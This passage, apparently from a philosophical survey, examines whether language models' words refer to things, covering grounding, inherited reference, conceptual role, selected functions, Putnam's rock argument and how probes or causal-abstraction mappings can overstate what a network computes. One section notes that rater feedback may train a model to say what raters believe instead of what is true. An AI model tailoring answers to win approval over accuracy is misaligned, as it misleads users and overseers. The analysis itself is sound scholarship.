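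On this account, the history of the name connects Luke to Peano. People who knew Peano used the name for him, others learned it from them, and the chain eventually reached Luke. The same could be true of "ball". English speakers have used the word for balls for centuries, and their writing is in the training text. An ant's trail that happened to spell "ball" would have no such history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model takes in strings that people have already used to refer, rather than the bare strings of letters that the grounding problem suggests. The model doesn't need to know the history of these words, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing the history of the name.

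Harnad could reply that Luke has grounded plenty of other words, such as "person" and "proof". Mandelkern and Linzen's last example involves someone who has no such words to build on. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages he forms with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to accept that he has joined the community of English speakers and that his words refer. But Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, and people may be relying on that when they judge that he means what he writes. A model's case is less clear, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled it.

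The philosophers Cappelen and Dever had defended a similar conclusion in 2021 and complained that the usual accounts of reference were too centred on human beings. One way to describe a word's history without mentioning anyone's mind is to look for its dominant causal source, an idea associated with the philosopher Gareth Evans. The word then refers to whatever most of the information attached to it came from. Most of what a model has absorbed about "ball", such as that balls roll and bounce, is in the text because of balls, so on this account the model's word "ball" refers to balls.

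This idea may give the wrong answer about Luke. If whoever wrote Luke's article confused Peano with Gödel, then Luke's one piece of information came from something Gödel did, so his "Peano" would refer to Gödel unless other people's information also counts. "Ball" is another problem because it can also mean a formal dance, and what the model has absorbed about gowns and orchestras came from dances. Mandelkern and Linzen think one can separate two senses by looking at the surrounding words or the model's activations, without asking what a speaker intended.

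### Whether passing a word on takes an intention

Saul Kripke, who made this account of names famous in the 1970s, added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he reuses the sound but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. A model that can't intend anything seems to fail this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a related requirement when they argue that chatbots' sentences are meaningless.

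How hard the condition is to meet depends on what the intention involves. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and if that intention determined who "Peano" refers to, he would be talking about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the condition must require only an intention to use the word for whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. This intention can't require explicit thoughts about communities and histories, because small children refer to balls without them. So the intention is just an implicit tendency to follow other speakers' usage. Luke has this tendency and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

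Other philosophers don't require this intention. Millière and Buckner report that Steffen Koch thinks a model's design can take its place. Developers build a model to reproduce the patterns in its training text, which ensures the continuity between old and new uses that Kripke's condition was meant to provide. A model that has learned from people's use of "ball" won't start using it for aardvarks on its own. Koch applies this argument to proper names and to words for natural kinds, like "gold". "Ball" is neither, since a ball can be made of almost anything, but the point about continuity seems to apply to it too.

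Jessica Pepp drops the requirement. She argues from cases of involuntary reference and from the way children use words that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass reference on. This may make reference too easy. Søgaard (2025) raises that objection to accounts based on a word's history in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, using the example of a model that has learned only that a full stop usually comes before a capital letter. This model has the same causal link to the training text as a good model does, so if the link is enough, its "ball" refers to balls just as well.

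Defenders can accept this, because Søgaard mainly objects that such a model understands nothing, and they claim only that its words refer. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Koch's version seems better than Pepp's because it preserves the purpose of Kripke's condition. On either version, inheriting reference takes little knowledge, so if a chatbot's "ball" refers to balls because of the word's past, that shows very little about what the chatbot has learned.

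### A library that names things

Lederman and Mahowald, who compared a model to a photocopier, think of it as a cultural technology like a library, not as a member of the community of speakers. A library's books are about things even though the library itself isn't a speaker. A model also writes new sentences, but on their account it builds them from words that already have meaning, so these have a derived meaning too.

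Unlike libraries, chatbots appear to name things. Suppose a chatbot draws a ball out of keyboard characters and says it will call the comma underneath "Pim". The name can't have inherited its connection to that comma from the training text, because the comma didn't exist when people wrote the text. Lederman and Mahowald raise this difficulty themselves and call it the novel reference problem.

Their solution, as Millière and Buckner describe it, is that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most manageable way to explain what it does. If the easiest explanation of the chatbot's later remarks about Pim is that it intends "Pim" to refer to the comma, then it does intend this. That would solve the problem, but it would also remove the attraction of the library comparison, which was that it explained meaning without giving models any intentions. A chatbot that can intend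 "Pim" to refer to a comma could presumably also intend "ball" to refer to balls.

Pepp suggests that a model might have something less than an intention, a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind, through processing what it has read and written. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, considers a more restrictive view, drawing on Evans, that models can use words meaningfully but can't be producers in a naming practice. Producers are the people whose dealings with a thing keep its name attached to it. On this view, "Pim" would need a user to take it up.

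Derived meaning might cover more cases than the library comparison suggests. A digital camera gives each picture a name like "IMG_0412", and the name refers to that picture because engineers wrote a rule that ties names to pictures, although no person chose the name and the camera has no intentions. Nobody wrote such a rule for "Pim". If training produced an equivalent, so that the model's activations reliably link "Pim" to the comma and its later answers depend on that link, the case starts to look like the camera's. Looking at the activations won't settle whether a rule that nobody wrote can make a word refer as an engineer's rule does, because that depends on where meaning comes from.

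### Meaning from relations among concepts

Some words are meaningful without referring to anything. People can discuss perpetual motion machines, which can't exist, and reason about where a king of San Francisco would live. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use such examples to argue that the grounding problem starts from the wrong idea of meaning. They think a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role, or how it relates to other concepts.

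One of their examples is a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or sprout wings and carry the letter away. Nobody learned the word by considering such cases, yet people would recognise them all as stamps, because what matters is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. Similarly, a ball could be made of ice or exist only in a video game, and people would still know what to call it from what players do with it. Another example is the law f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration. Most people couldn't say what mass ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them.

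If a word's meaning depends on its role, a model that never meets a ball could still learn much of what "ball" means. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which no one can work out from its training data or objective. Piantadosi and Hill think text contains enough clues because people drew on their concepts to write it. They compare text to a projection, which records only some aspects of a thing, and point out that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct a whole system from measurements of a single quantity over time.

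A ball swinging on a string gives a simple illustration. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v. An observer who records only the position, once every short interval Δ, can recover the velocity from successive entries:

v ≈ (x(t + Δ) − x(t)) / Δ

The log implicitly contains velocities that it doesn't list, and text might similarly contain relations among concepts that no sentence spells out. But the mathematical results hold only under certain conditions, and nobody has shown that text meets them. A network may also fail to learn information that is present in its data. Piantadosi and Hill say that one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, since gravity produced them, but Vafa and colleagues' network, trained only on the movements of planets, didn't learn one.

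A more basic objection is that relations among symbols don't fix what the symbols are about. For example, the same electrical circuit computes either "and" or "or", depending on how one interprets its voltages. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes one network of concepts the right one for our world when indefinitely many are coherent. A novelist could describe an invented game so thoroughly that every word for its equipment had a detailed role, but the equipment still wouldn't exist. Some further connection to the world has to explain why "ball" refers to something real.

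Millière and Buckner mention two other difficulties. If a concept's meaning is its whole role, any change to a person's beliefs about balls could change what "ball" means, and with it the meaning of every related word. In the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory, roles connected what a creature senses with what it does, and a text model has no such connection in any straightforward sense.

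Piantadosi and Hill can answer part of this. They hold that meaning grows richer by degrees, as the meaning of "water" did when chemists discovered its composition, so a small change in a word's role changes its meaning only slightly. They also allow that reference is part of some concepts' roles. But "ball" is surely one of those concepts. When a chatbot says that the ball has rolled into the pond, a particular ball must be in the pond for the sentence to be true. Conceptual role explains how the sentence could have some meaning of its own, but something else has to explain how it is about that ball.

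### Translation without a dictionary

Søgaard thinks relations between words can do more than this, and his evidence comes from translation. Researchers can train one network on English and another on Spanish, with no translated texts, and then work out from the networks alone which words correspond. The method relies on the distances between words, which tend to be similar in the two languages.

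| English words | Distance | Spanish words | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball, kick | 2 | pelota, patear | 2 |
| ball, snow | 5 | nieve, pelota | 5 |
| kick, snow | 6 | nieve, patear | 6 |

Someone who knows no Spanish can see that "ball" appears in both the pairs at distances 2 and 5, and that "pelota" is the only Spanish word that does. So "pelota" should mean "ball", and it does. Real networks have many thousands of words and the distances match only roughly, so a program searches for one transformation W, similar to a rotation, that aligns the English words with the Spanish ones as closely as possible. If x is the list of numbers for "ball" and y is the list for "pelota", then Wx ≈ y.

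Søgaard argues that if language models learned only syntax and relations among the words of a language, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them this way. Since people can, he concludes that the models must have learned something more, which he takes to be a form of reference.

The first premise is the weak one. The distances in the table are relations among words, and they were enough for translation. Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of translation as evidence that meaning comes from conceptual role. But two of Harnad's dictionaries could match each other perfectly without the word "ball" in either one referring to an actual ball.

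Søgaard partly concedes this by distinguishing strong reference, to the world itself, from weak reference, to another representation of the world, and he claims evidence only for the weak kind. In his better examples, which go beyond language, researchers matched language models' representations to those of image networks and to recordings of brain activity. An image network's representation of a ball does depend on light that bounced off a ball. But these studies still match one set of representations to another, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what connects either set to balls.

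The most likely explanation for the translation results is that English and Spanish speakers live among the same things. For example, people everywhere kick balls more often than they kick snow. So the results are good evidence that a model's states carry information about the world. The accounts differ on what else reference requires and whether a match in structure could supply it. Søgaard thinks structure determines what colour words refer to, while a word's history determines what names like "Peano" refer to.

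### States with the job of tracking balls

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but can't be wrong about it, so carrying information isn't enough for being about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore apply to language models the theory used to explain what a frog's fly detector represents. On this theory, a model's internal state is about balls only if it carries information about balls and training kept it for that reason, so that tracking balls is its function.

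A model's states can meet the first requirement through text. People see balls and write about them, so their text carries information about balls. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks or ancient cities. The second requirement is harder to meet, because pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict words. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting words is only about relations within language.

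Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution relies on the training that comes after text prediction. Suppose someone asks whether an iron ball or a wooden ball of the same size lands first when both are dropped from shoulder height. Many people would say the iron one, and a text predictor does well by giving the same answer. In fact the two land almost together. If the people who rate the model's answers check them for accuracy, the later training favours the true answer over the popular one. Internal states that help the model give true answers are then kept because they carry information about balls, and not just about sentences.

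This would also make error possible without a reader. Suppose a state in the model has acquired the function of indicating that a ball is unsupported. If that state becomes active when the text describes a ball on a shelf, it misrepresents the ball, even if nobody ever sees the reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't infer that the model understands anything or has a mind.

However, training directly rewards a rater's approval. A frog that snaps at a pebble goes hungry whatever anyone believes, but a model is rewarded for saying that the iron ball lands first if the rater believes it, whether or not it does. The function of the model's states might then be to track what raters accept. The argument that the model's words refer to the world is strongest where raters check answers against the world and weakest where they rely on impressions.

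Grindrod objects that this later training is too small a part of the process to be what gives a model's words meaning. GPT-3 wrote impressive text before anyone had tuned it on feedback, and it would be odd if its sentences became meaningful only after a relatively small adjustment. He agrees with Butlin that pretraining can't supply the missing function, since a model could learn to continue text in an elaborate artificial language that nobody had given any meaning. He concludes that a chatbot's words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, and that theories of how mental states get their content are the wrong way to explain this. His position is close to the inheritance view.

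The size of the adjustment made by later training doesn't seem decisive, because a state's function depends on why the state persists, and a short period of selection can change that. The objection that later training is marginal is also weaker now, since companies rely on it much more than they did when GPT-3 appeared.

In a sharper objection, Søgaard imagines a pretrained model so good that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The models before and after training are therefore identical, but on this theory only one has states that refer to balls. If people shared copies of both online, nobody could tell by examining a copy whether its "ball" referred to anything, which Søgaard finds absurd.

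Theories based on history always have consequences like this, and some of them are acceptable. A perfect forgery of a banknote is identical to a real one, but only the real one is money, because of where it came from. Still, people can spend either note until somebody discovers the forgery, and the two models would likewise produce the same sentences about balls. If reference depends on history, a difference in reference can't explain any difference in how identical models behave.

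### Why images and a body may not matter

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to balls without images or a body, since a model trained on text and feedback can meet both of their requirements. To show that images and a body are not sufficient either, they imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth. Millions of people have one, and a network trains on the recordings until it can continue any of them realistically. It can produce the sight of a ball leaving a foot, the thud, and the movement of the leg.

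This network links words to sensations as richly as anyone could want. But it is still trained to predict the next few seconds of a recording, and all its information comes through other people's contact with balls. In those respects it is like a model that predicts text. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree. In their view, it lets the network's states carry more information without giving those states the function of carrying it.

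They say the same about simpler cases. A model that takes in photographs may have learned only patterns of pixels. A language model that turns "kick the ball" into instructions for a robot's leg gains nothing if a separate controller that it never learned from does the kicking.

Their view has an odd consequence for V-JEPA, the network that learned from video that unsupported things fall. Its states may refer to nothing, because it was trained only to predict missing pieces of video, while a chatbot that has never processed an image of a ball could refer to balls because raters marked its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière could soften this consequence, since they tentatively suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces is the best way to predict the next move. Falling objects might be regular enough to count as well. But their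 argument depends less on feedback if prediction is enough in more domains.

Harnad disagrees. He argues that a word is connected to balls by the ability to recognise and manipulate them, which feedback on sentences can't provide, however much a model gets. The disagreement is partly about what each side is trying to explain. Harnad asks what would make the word mean something to the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make the model's states about balls. A state could be about balls without meaning anything to the system that contains it, as is presumably true of states in the early parts of a person's visual system.

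### Models that act and see the result

Some newer systems learn from action, which brings the two sides closer. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which developers train on images, language, data about the robot's own position, and records of movements. They argue that training keeps at least some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that produce a particular result in the world. If a robot gets its reward only when the ball is in the bin, it loses the reward when an internal state misrepresents where the ball is, and the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Such a robot can also recognise balls and pick them up, as Harnad requires.

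This depends on how the robot is trained. A robot that learns by copying recorded movements succeeds when it matches the recording, much as a language model succeeds when it matches the text. Success is tied directly to the ball only when the training depends on where the ball ends up.

Developers also train language models on tasks where the model writes a program, runs it and gets a reward if it works. The reward depends on the result of running the program, so this avoids the problem of the gullible rater. On the selected-function account, there is a good case that these models' words refer to files, errors and programs. The case is weaker for "ball", unless the model's tools let it find out what a real ball did.

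Tools also make it harder to say what does the referring. A chatbot might get a ball's position from a camera program, save it in a file, and read the file an hour later. The model's weights contain nothing about that ball, and its activations carry the position only while it is processing the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, to the model, tools and files together, or to a loop that runs over time, and they suggest that different components may get their content in different ways.

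They also warn that a model's states may not divide the world as people do. Training could give a state the function of tracking something that matters for reward but has no name in English. The state that usually accompanies "ball" might include oranges and rolled-up socks, because they behave like balls when thrown, and exclude a ball stuck in mud.

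## How complicated the mapping to reality may be

If training gave a model a single state for balls, oranges and rolled-up socks, reading that state would require a mapping that allowed for the odd grouping. It would be unfair to rule out such mappings, because nobody designed the model's internal code for human readers. But if we allow any mapping at all, we can interpret almost anything as representing a falling ball.

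Suppose a ball drops from 20 metres. If we take g as 10 metres per second squared and ignore air resistance, its height in metres after t seconds is 20 − 5t², so it is at 20 metres at the start, at 15 metres after one second and on the ground after two. A counter beside it starts at 0 and only adds one every second. Someone who reads 0 as 20 metres, 1 as 15 metres and 2 as 0 metres gets the ball's correct height each second from the counter.

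| Seconds | Counter | Height, drop from 20 m | Height, drop from 45 m | Height and speed in a better device, drop from 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 45 | 45, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 40 | 40, 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 25, 20 |
| 3 | 3 | on the ground | 0 | 0, 30 |

For a drop from 45 metres, that reading is wrong from the start. Somebody has to write a new table, and they have to know the physics to write it before the ball falls. The better device stores the ball's height and its downward speed. Every second it lowers the height by the speed plus 5, then adds 10 to the speed. The same rule, that the first number is the height in metres, gives a correct reading for every drop.

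The device also handles outside changes. Suppose someone catches the ball one second into the drop from 20 metres and immediately lets go. Its speed goes back to 0, so we set the device to (15, 0). The device then moves to (10, 10), which correctly puts the ball at 10 metres a second later. The counter still goes from 1 to 2, which the table wrongly translates as a ball on the ground.

People clearly supply the understanding in the case of the counter, but they don't seem to in the case of the device. Which of the two a language model resembles depends partly on how complicated we let the mapping to reality be.

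### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 Putnam argued that a table like the counter's can match an ordinary rock to any computation. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the argument step by step. A finite-state automaton is an idealised machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

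Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation and gravity from a rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total condition twice. We can call its condition during the first minute s₁, during the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. If A means "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B means "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method would let us describe a rock as going through 20, 15 and 0.

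Putnam was attacking the idea that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, then either rocks have minds or the idea is wrong. Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail. The electrical panel is a small example of the same problem, since it computes "and" or "or" depending on how one reads its voltages.

Matches of structure are just as easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces this worry back at least to 1928, when Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that physics tells us only about the structure of the world. Heights of 20, 15 and 0 metres are structured by which is above which: 20 is above 15 and 0, and 15 is above 0. A cup, a coin and a shoe have the same structure if we pair the cup with the coin, the cup with the shoe, and the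 coin with the shoe. In mathematics any list of pairs counts as a relation, so this relation exists whenever the three objects do. Saying that some objects have a given structure therefore means only that there are enough of them.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers objects that the rock matches the machine only in what happened during those seven minutes. A real machine in state A would go to B however it came to be in A, and it has rules for states that it doesn't enter on a given run. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition that the table doesn't list. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that conditions like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" are artificial, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and artificial states.

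So Chalmers requires the match to hold for what would have happened as well as for what did. He then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. If the counter has a dial with a position for every starting height, and a table has an entry for each combination of dial position and count, the table covers every drop, including drops that never take place. It still fails when somebody catches the ball, because nothing in the counter responds to the catch. That can be fixed if the counter also records everything anyone does to the ball and the table has an entry for every possible history.

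Chalmers shows that a system with such a dial and record runs every automaton that would give the same outputs for the same inputs. A system like this that always outputs 0 would count as running a long test for prime numbers, if that test also outputs 0 whatever it finds.

He therefore adds a stricter condition. The automaton's states must have parts, each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect each other as the parts do. In a model of a falling ball, one region would hold the height and another the speed. Catching the ball would change the speed but not the height, and the next height would depend on both. The better device could easily meet this condition, but the counter with its dial and record doesn't, because no region of it holds the speed.

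Bishop (2002) answers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period any open system still goes through the states of a program's run. That may matter to someone who thinks a mind depends only on what actually happens in a brain, but it matters less here, because a causal model has to be right about what would happen if someone changed something. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run several complex automata at once. If so, Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks but may not single out one computation as the one a system performs.

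### The waterfall that plays chess

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) asks what it would take to use one of these matches. He quotes Searle's claim, applied to waterfalls among other things, that everything "will have some description under which it behaves as if it were intelligent". A waterfall turns each starting arrangement of water into a final one. It plays chess if we label the starting arrangements as chess positions and the final ones as good replies.

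To get a chess move out of the waterfall, someone would have to work out which arrangement of water stands for the position on the board, let the water fall, and work out which move the result stands for. Aaronson thinks any method for doing the translation would solve the chess problem by itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for every chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory. He has no proof, but the conjecture expresses the suspicion that the waterfall isn't really playing chess without relying on intuitions about meaning.

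The same test separates the counter from the device. Whoever wrote the table for 45 metres had to work out that 45 − 5 × 2² is 25, and could have made the same prediction with a wristwatch, so we lose nothing by taking the counter away. But without the device, we can't use the rule that the first number is the height to predict anything.

Aaronson admits that the test assumes a reasonable way of writing problems down. For example, factoring a number would be trivial if people wrote every number as a list of its prime factors. Under the version of the requirement in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), a match has substance only if one can establish it with tools too weak to solve the problem on their own.

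This is different from asking for a short mapping. For the counter with a dial, the short rule "dial minus 5 times the count squared" could replace the whole table, but that rule is the law of falling bodies. A long list of which sensor covers which part of a room may be harmless, because nobody could use the list alone to predict where a robot will go.

### Probes that do the work themselves

A probe is a mapping, so it can do the computation in place of the model, just as the table did in place of the counter. Suppose a prompt says that a ball fell from 45 metres and asks for its height after two seconds. The model's activations will contain the 45 and the 2 in some form, since the model has just read them. A large enough probe could recover both numbers and calculate 25 metres, whether or not the model had. Li and colleagues point out that when a mapping is very complicated, its success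 mostly shows that the data contained the information and that the network didn't destroy it.

Researchers usually prefer linear probes because they can only take a weighted sum of the activations. If the activations held a falling object's starting height h and the time t as two numbers, no weighted sum of them would equal the object's height, h − 5t², at every time, because a weighted sum can't square t. If a linear probe succeeded, that would suggest the network had already squared t.

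Even a linear probe, however, can produce the right answer when the network hasn't computed it. The network might have one number that is 1 when the time is one second and 0 otherwise, another that does the same for two seconds, and so on. The probe could then learn to subtract 5, 20 or 45 metres according to which number is 1. In that case the probe would have memorised the table, and the network would have represented only the time.

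In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No network could have learned those labels in training, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. A probe's score on the real task is impressive to the extent that it exceeds its score on the control task. For the ball, a control task could replace the true distances of 5, 20 and 45 metres with random ones such as 7, 31 and 12. The probe that memorised the table would learn these just as easily, but a probe that relied on the network's own squaring would fail.

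Li and colleagues, who draw heavily on this work, suggest a related check that replaces the first part of the trained network with a random function. If an equally simple probe works just as well on the random version, what the probe found can't be attributed to training.

Their requirement that no equally simple formula work on the raw input is also easy to violate by accident. Suppose that a network predicts a falling ball's next height from its earlier heights, and that a linear probe finds the ball's speed in the network's activations. A researcher could mistake this for a discovery because the data contain no speeds, but the probe could have got the speed from two heights in the input, without the network. One second into the drop from 20 metres, the speed is (20 − 15) + 5 = 10 metres per second, and the same formula works at every later second of every drop.

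Li and colleagues add that finding a height in the activations is unsurprising if the network's task is to output that height. They call a world model "emergent" when one can't read it from the output as simply as from the activations.

A probe may also find information that the network ignores. In a 2017 example that Li and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that a single number inside it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed that number at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and at another value it wrote negative ones. This activation edit showed that the network used the information in that number, though the number alone didn't determine the next character.

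### Matching any network to any algorithm

The information that researchers want to edit is usually spread over many numbers, so they also need a mapping to make the edit. Suppose a device stores two numbers for a ball, its height plus its speed and its height minus its speed. For the drop from 45 metres, the device goes through (45, 45), (50, 30), (45, 5) and (30, −30). The height is always half the sum of the two numbers. To raise the ball by 15 metres without changing its speed, we add 15 to both. Similarly, researchers recode a network's activations with a reversible mapping, change the part that should hold the height, and translate the result back.

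Sometimes the mapping needs only a simple recoding of the network's activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers couldn't find these steps in groups of individual neurons, but they did find them after rotating the activations, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of several.

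*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers if the mapping between them can be as complicated as one likes. For example, a network might correctly answer questions about the heights of falling balls. One algorithm for this updates the height and speed second by second, another uses the formula, and a third looks the answer up in an enormous table. With unrestricted mappings, the network matches all three. Editing its activations to swap in values from other questions will also have the effect that each algorithm predicts.

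The theorem makes these assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts |
| No lost information | Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output |
| Enough room | The network can hold the algorithm's steps in the right order |
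| Success | The network solves the task |

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for current networks, although the middle ones can fail in some cases. The assumptions also suggest how the mapping works. Each layer's activations identify the input exactly, so the mapping can in effect look up the question and work out the algorithm's variables for it. Every output is reachable from every layer, so the mapping can translate an edited variable into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. Such a mapping requires perfect information about the network's activations and structure. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, which means it fits the cases at hand so closely that it may be useless for others.

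A proof that these mappings exist doesn't show that anyone could find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings of increasing power on actual networks. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to continue with "Juana". They tried to match the model to an algorithm that first checks the order in which the names appear and then picks one. They used small models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and untrained copies whose weights were random.

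The untrained copies couldn't do the task, so the theorem's last assumption didn't hold for them. Yet with a powerful mapping, edits to untrained models of every size had the predicted effect 100% of the time. A network with random weights has no method for picking out Juana, so the method must have come from the mapping. Edits to a much smaller untrained network had the predicted effect over 80% of the time on a simpler yes-or-no task.

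If a powerful mapping determines how to edit a model's activations, a successful edit may show only what the mapping learned. Activation edits therefore may not be safer evidence than probes.

Two further results suggest how to tell the difference. The most powerful mapping worked almost perfectly throughout training, even before the largest model started to learn the task at about 3,000 steps, whereas a linear mapping's success rose roughly in line with the model's own. The powerful mappings also worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences contained names that hadn't been used to train the mappings. They had the same weakness as the counter's table, which doesn't work for a new starting height.

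Sutter and colleagues conclude that linear mappings may miss information a network uses, but that with no limit on a mapping's complexity, any network can be matched to any algorithm. They know of no principled way to set that limit.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because these matches also hold for hypothetical changes to the network. They accept that the network implements all the algorithms in a minimal sense, but deny that every such match explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined. For instance, if a mapping captures how a network decides whether a price lies between two limits, it should still help predict the network's answers when the prices are in Turkish lira.

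They place Richens and Everitt's theorem in the same family of results because it also sets no limit on how complicated the mapping to the agent's causal model may be.

### Codes that only the system can read

A limit on the mapping's complexity can also be too strict, because a system's code has to suit the system, not an outsider. A person can catch a ball because later areas of the brain respond to the firing of cells in the visual system, even though nobody could look at that firing and see a ball. Suppose the device that stores height and speed scrambled its numbers after every step and unscrambled them before the next. An outsider would need a complicated mapping to read them, but the device would still predict every drop without help.

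Geiger and colleagues cite a real example of a nonlinear code, in small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored several symbols on top of each other in the same activations, and could use this code to repeat the sequence. A symbol's direction showed which symbol it was, and its size showed its position in the sequence, so the researchers compared the arrangement to an onion. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large language model trained on text.

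A complicated mapping doesn't count against a system that does the decoding itself. The untrained models don't meet this condition, because the researchers' mapping did the decoding and the models' own later layers couldn't produce the right name.

We also have to check which stage of the system computes the answer. Suppose that an early layer of a language model holds only "45 metres" and "two seconds", and that later layers calculate the 25 metres. A powerful probe could get 25 from the early layer, and the later layers would use what is there, but the early layer would not yet contain the answer.

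One reason to use linear probes doesn't depend on human convenience. A network's layers work largely by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so later layers can easily use what a linear probe can read. This is only a rule of thumb, as the onion example shows.

### Correspondences that the system exploits

As Williams explains it, the philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that a match between a system's internal states and the world helps make those states represent the world only if the system uses the match.

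One requirement is that the system's processing responds to the relation between its internal states. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Someone could match their shades to an ordering of things in the world, such as the heights of balls, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. The same requirement deals with Newman's problem, which is that we can always define a relation by listing pairs of objects. Very few such lists pick out a difference that some mechanism responds to.

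Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* applies this to network design. Language models contain attention heads, which compare the activations for one token with those for another, so a model can use how close two sets of activations are. An older design, the recurrent network, compresses everything into one list of numbers and has no operation for making that comparison, so the closeness may exist without affecting what the network does.

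Williams describes an experiment that gives some evidence of such use in language models. When a model gave Warsaw as the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular list of numbers to its activations. The researchers added the same list to the model's activations in prompts about other countries. This pushed the answer toward Beijing for China and toward Mogadishu for Somalia, but it had no effect in 37% of cases. The same country-to-capital relation thus influenced many different answers, although the mechanism is clearly more complicated than a single addition.

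Shea also requires that the closeness of the match explain the system's success. The distances between a frog's brain states might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to the distances between its states. But the frog catches flies equally well wherever the asteroids are. A rat's brain contains cells that are active when the rat is in particular places, and the connections between these cells mirror which places are near each other. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the rat finds short routes because of this match and would get lost if the match were poor.

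This part is harder to establish for language models, because text has a structure of its own. In some models, the activations for colour words are arranged roughly as the colours are. Williams points out that these models might be exploiting a match with how people use colour words, and that the match with the colours themselves could be a side effect. Telling the two apart requires knowing what counts as success for the model. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but a good prediction of what people write. Williams thinks it is a real possibility that models trained on text exploit matches with the world, but that this depends on how their training defines success.

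In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) thinks it is a mistake to tie representation to success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt. Using the map to soak up spilled milk wouldn't count, because the map's content makes no difference.

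Yetman's version seems more useful for testing causal models. A device that added 9 to the speed each second instead of 10 would get every later height slightly wrong, but it would still contain a model of a falling ball. We could tell because changing its stored speed would change its answers as a change of speed should. Shea's requirement is more relevant to what the model is about. If we read the height as the distance left, the two numbers in the device that adds 10 would fit a toy car speeding up toward a wall as well as a falling ball. Only the device's purpose or history could give us a reason to say that they represent the ball.

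### Four tests for a mapping

Researchers can get four practical tests from these arguments. The mapping should stay fixed once chosen, work on new cases, and take less effort than solving the problem. Activation edits made through it should also have the effect it predicts.

| Test | Counter read by a table | Untrained language model read by a powerful mapping | Device that stores height and speed |
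|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mapping stay fixed? | No, each starting height needs a new table | Yes, once its own training ends | Yes |
| Does it work on new cases? | No | On new sentences, but not on new names | Yes |
| Does it cost less than solving the problem? | No, writing the table requires the answers | No, it learns to do the task | Yes |
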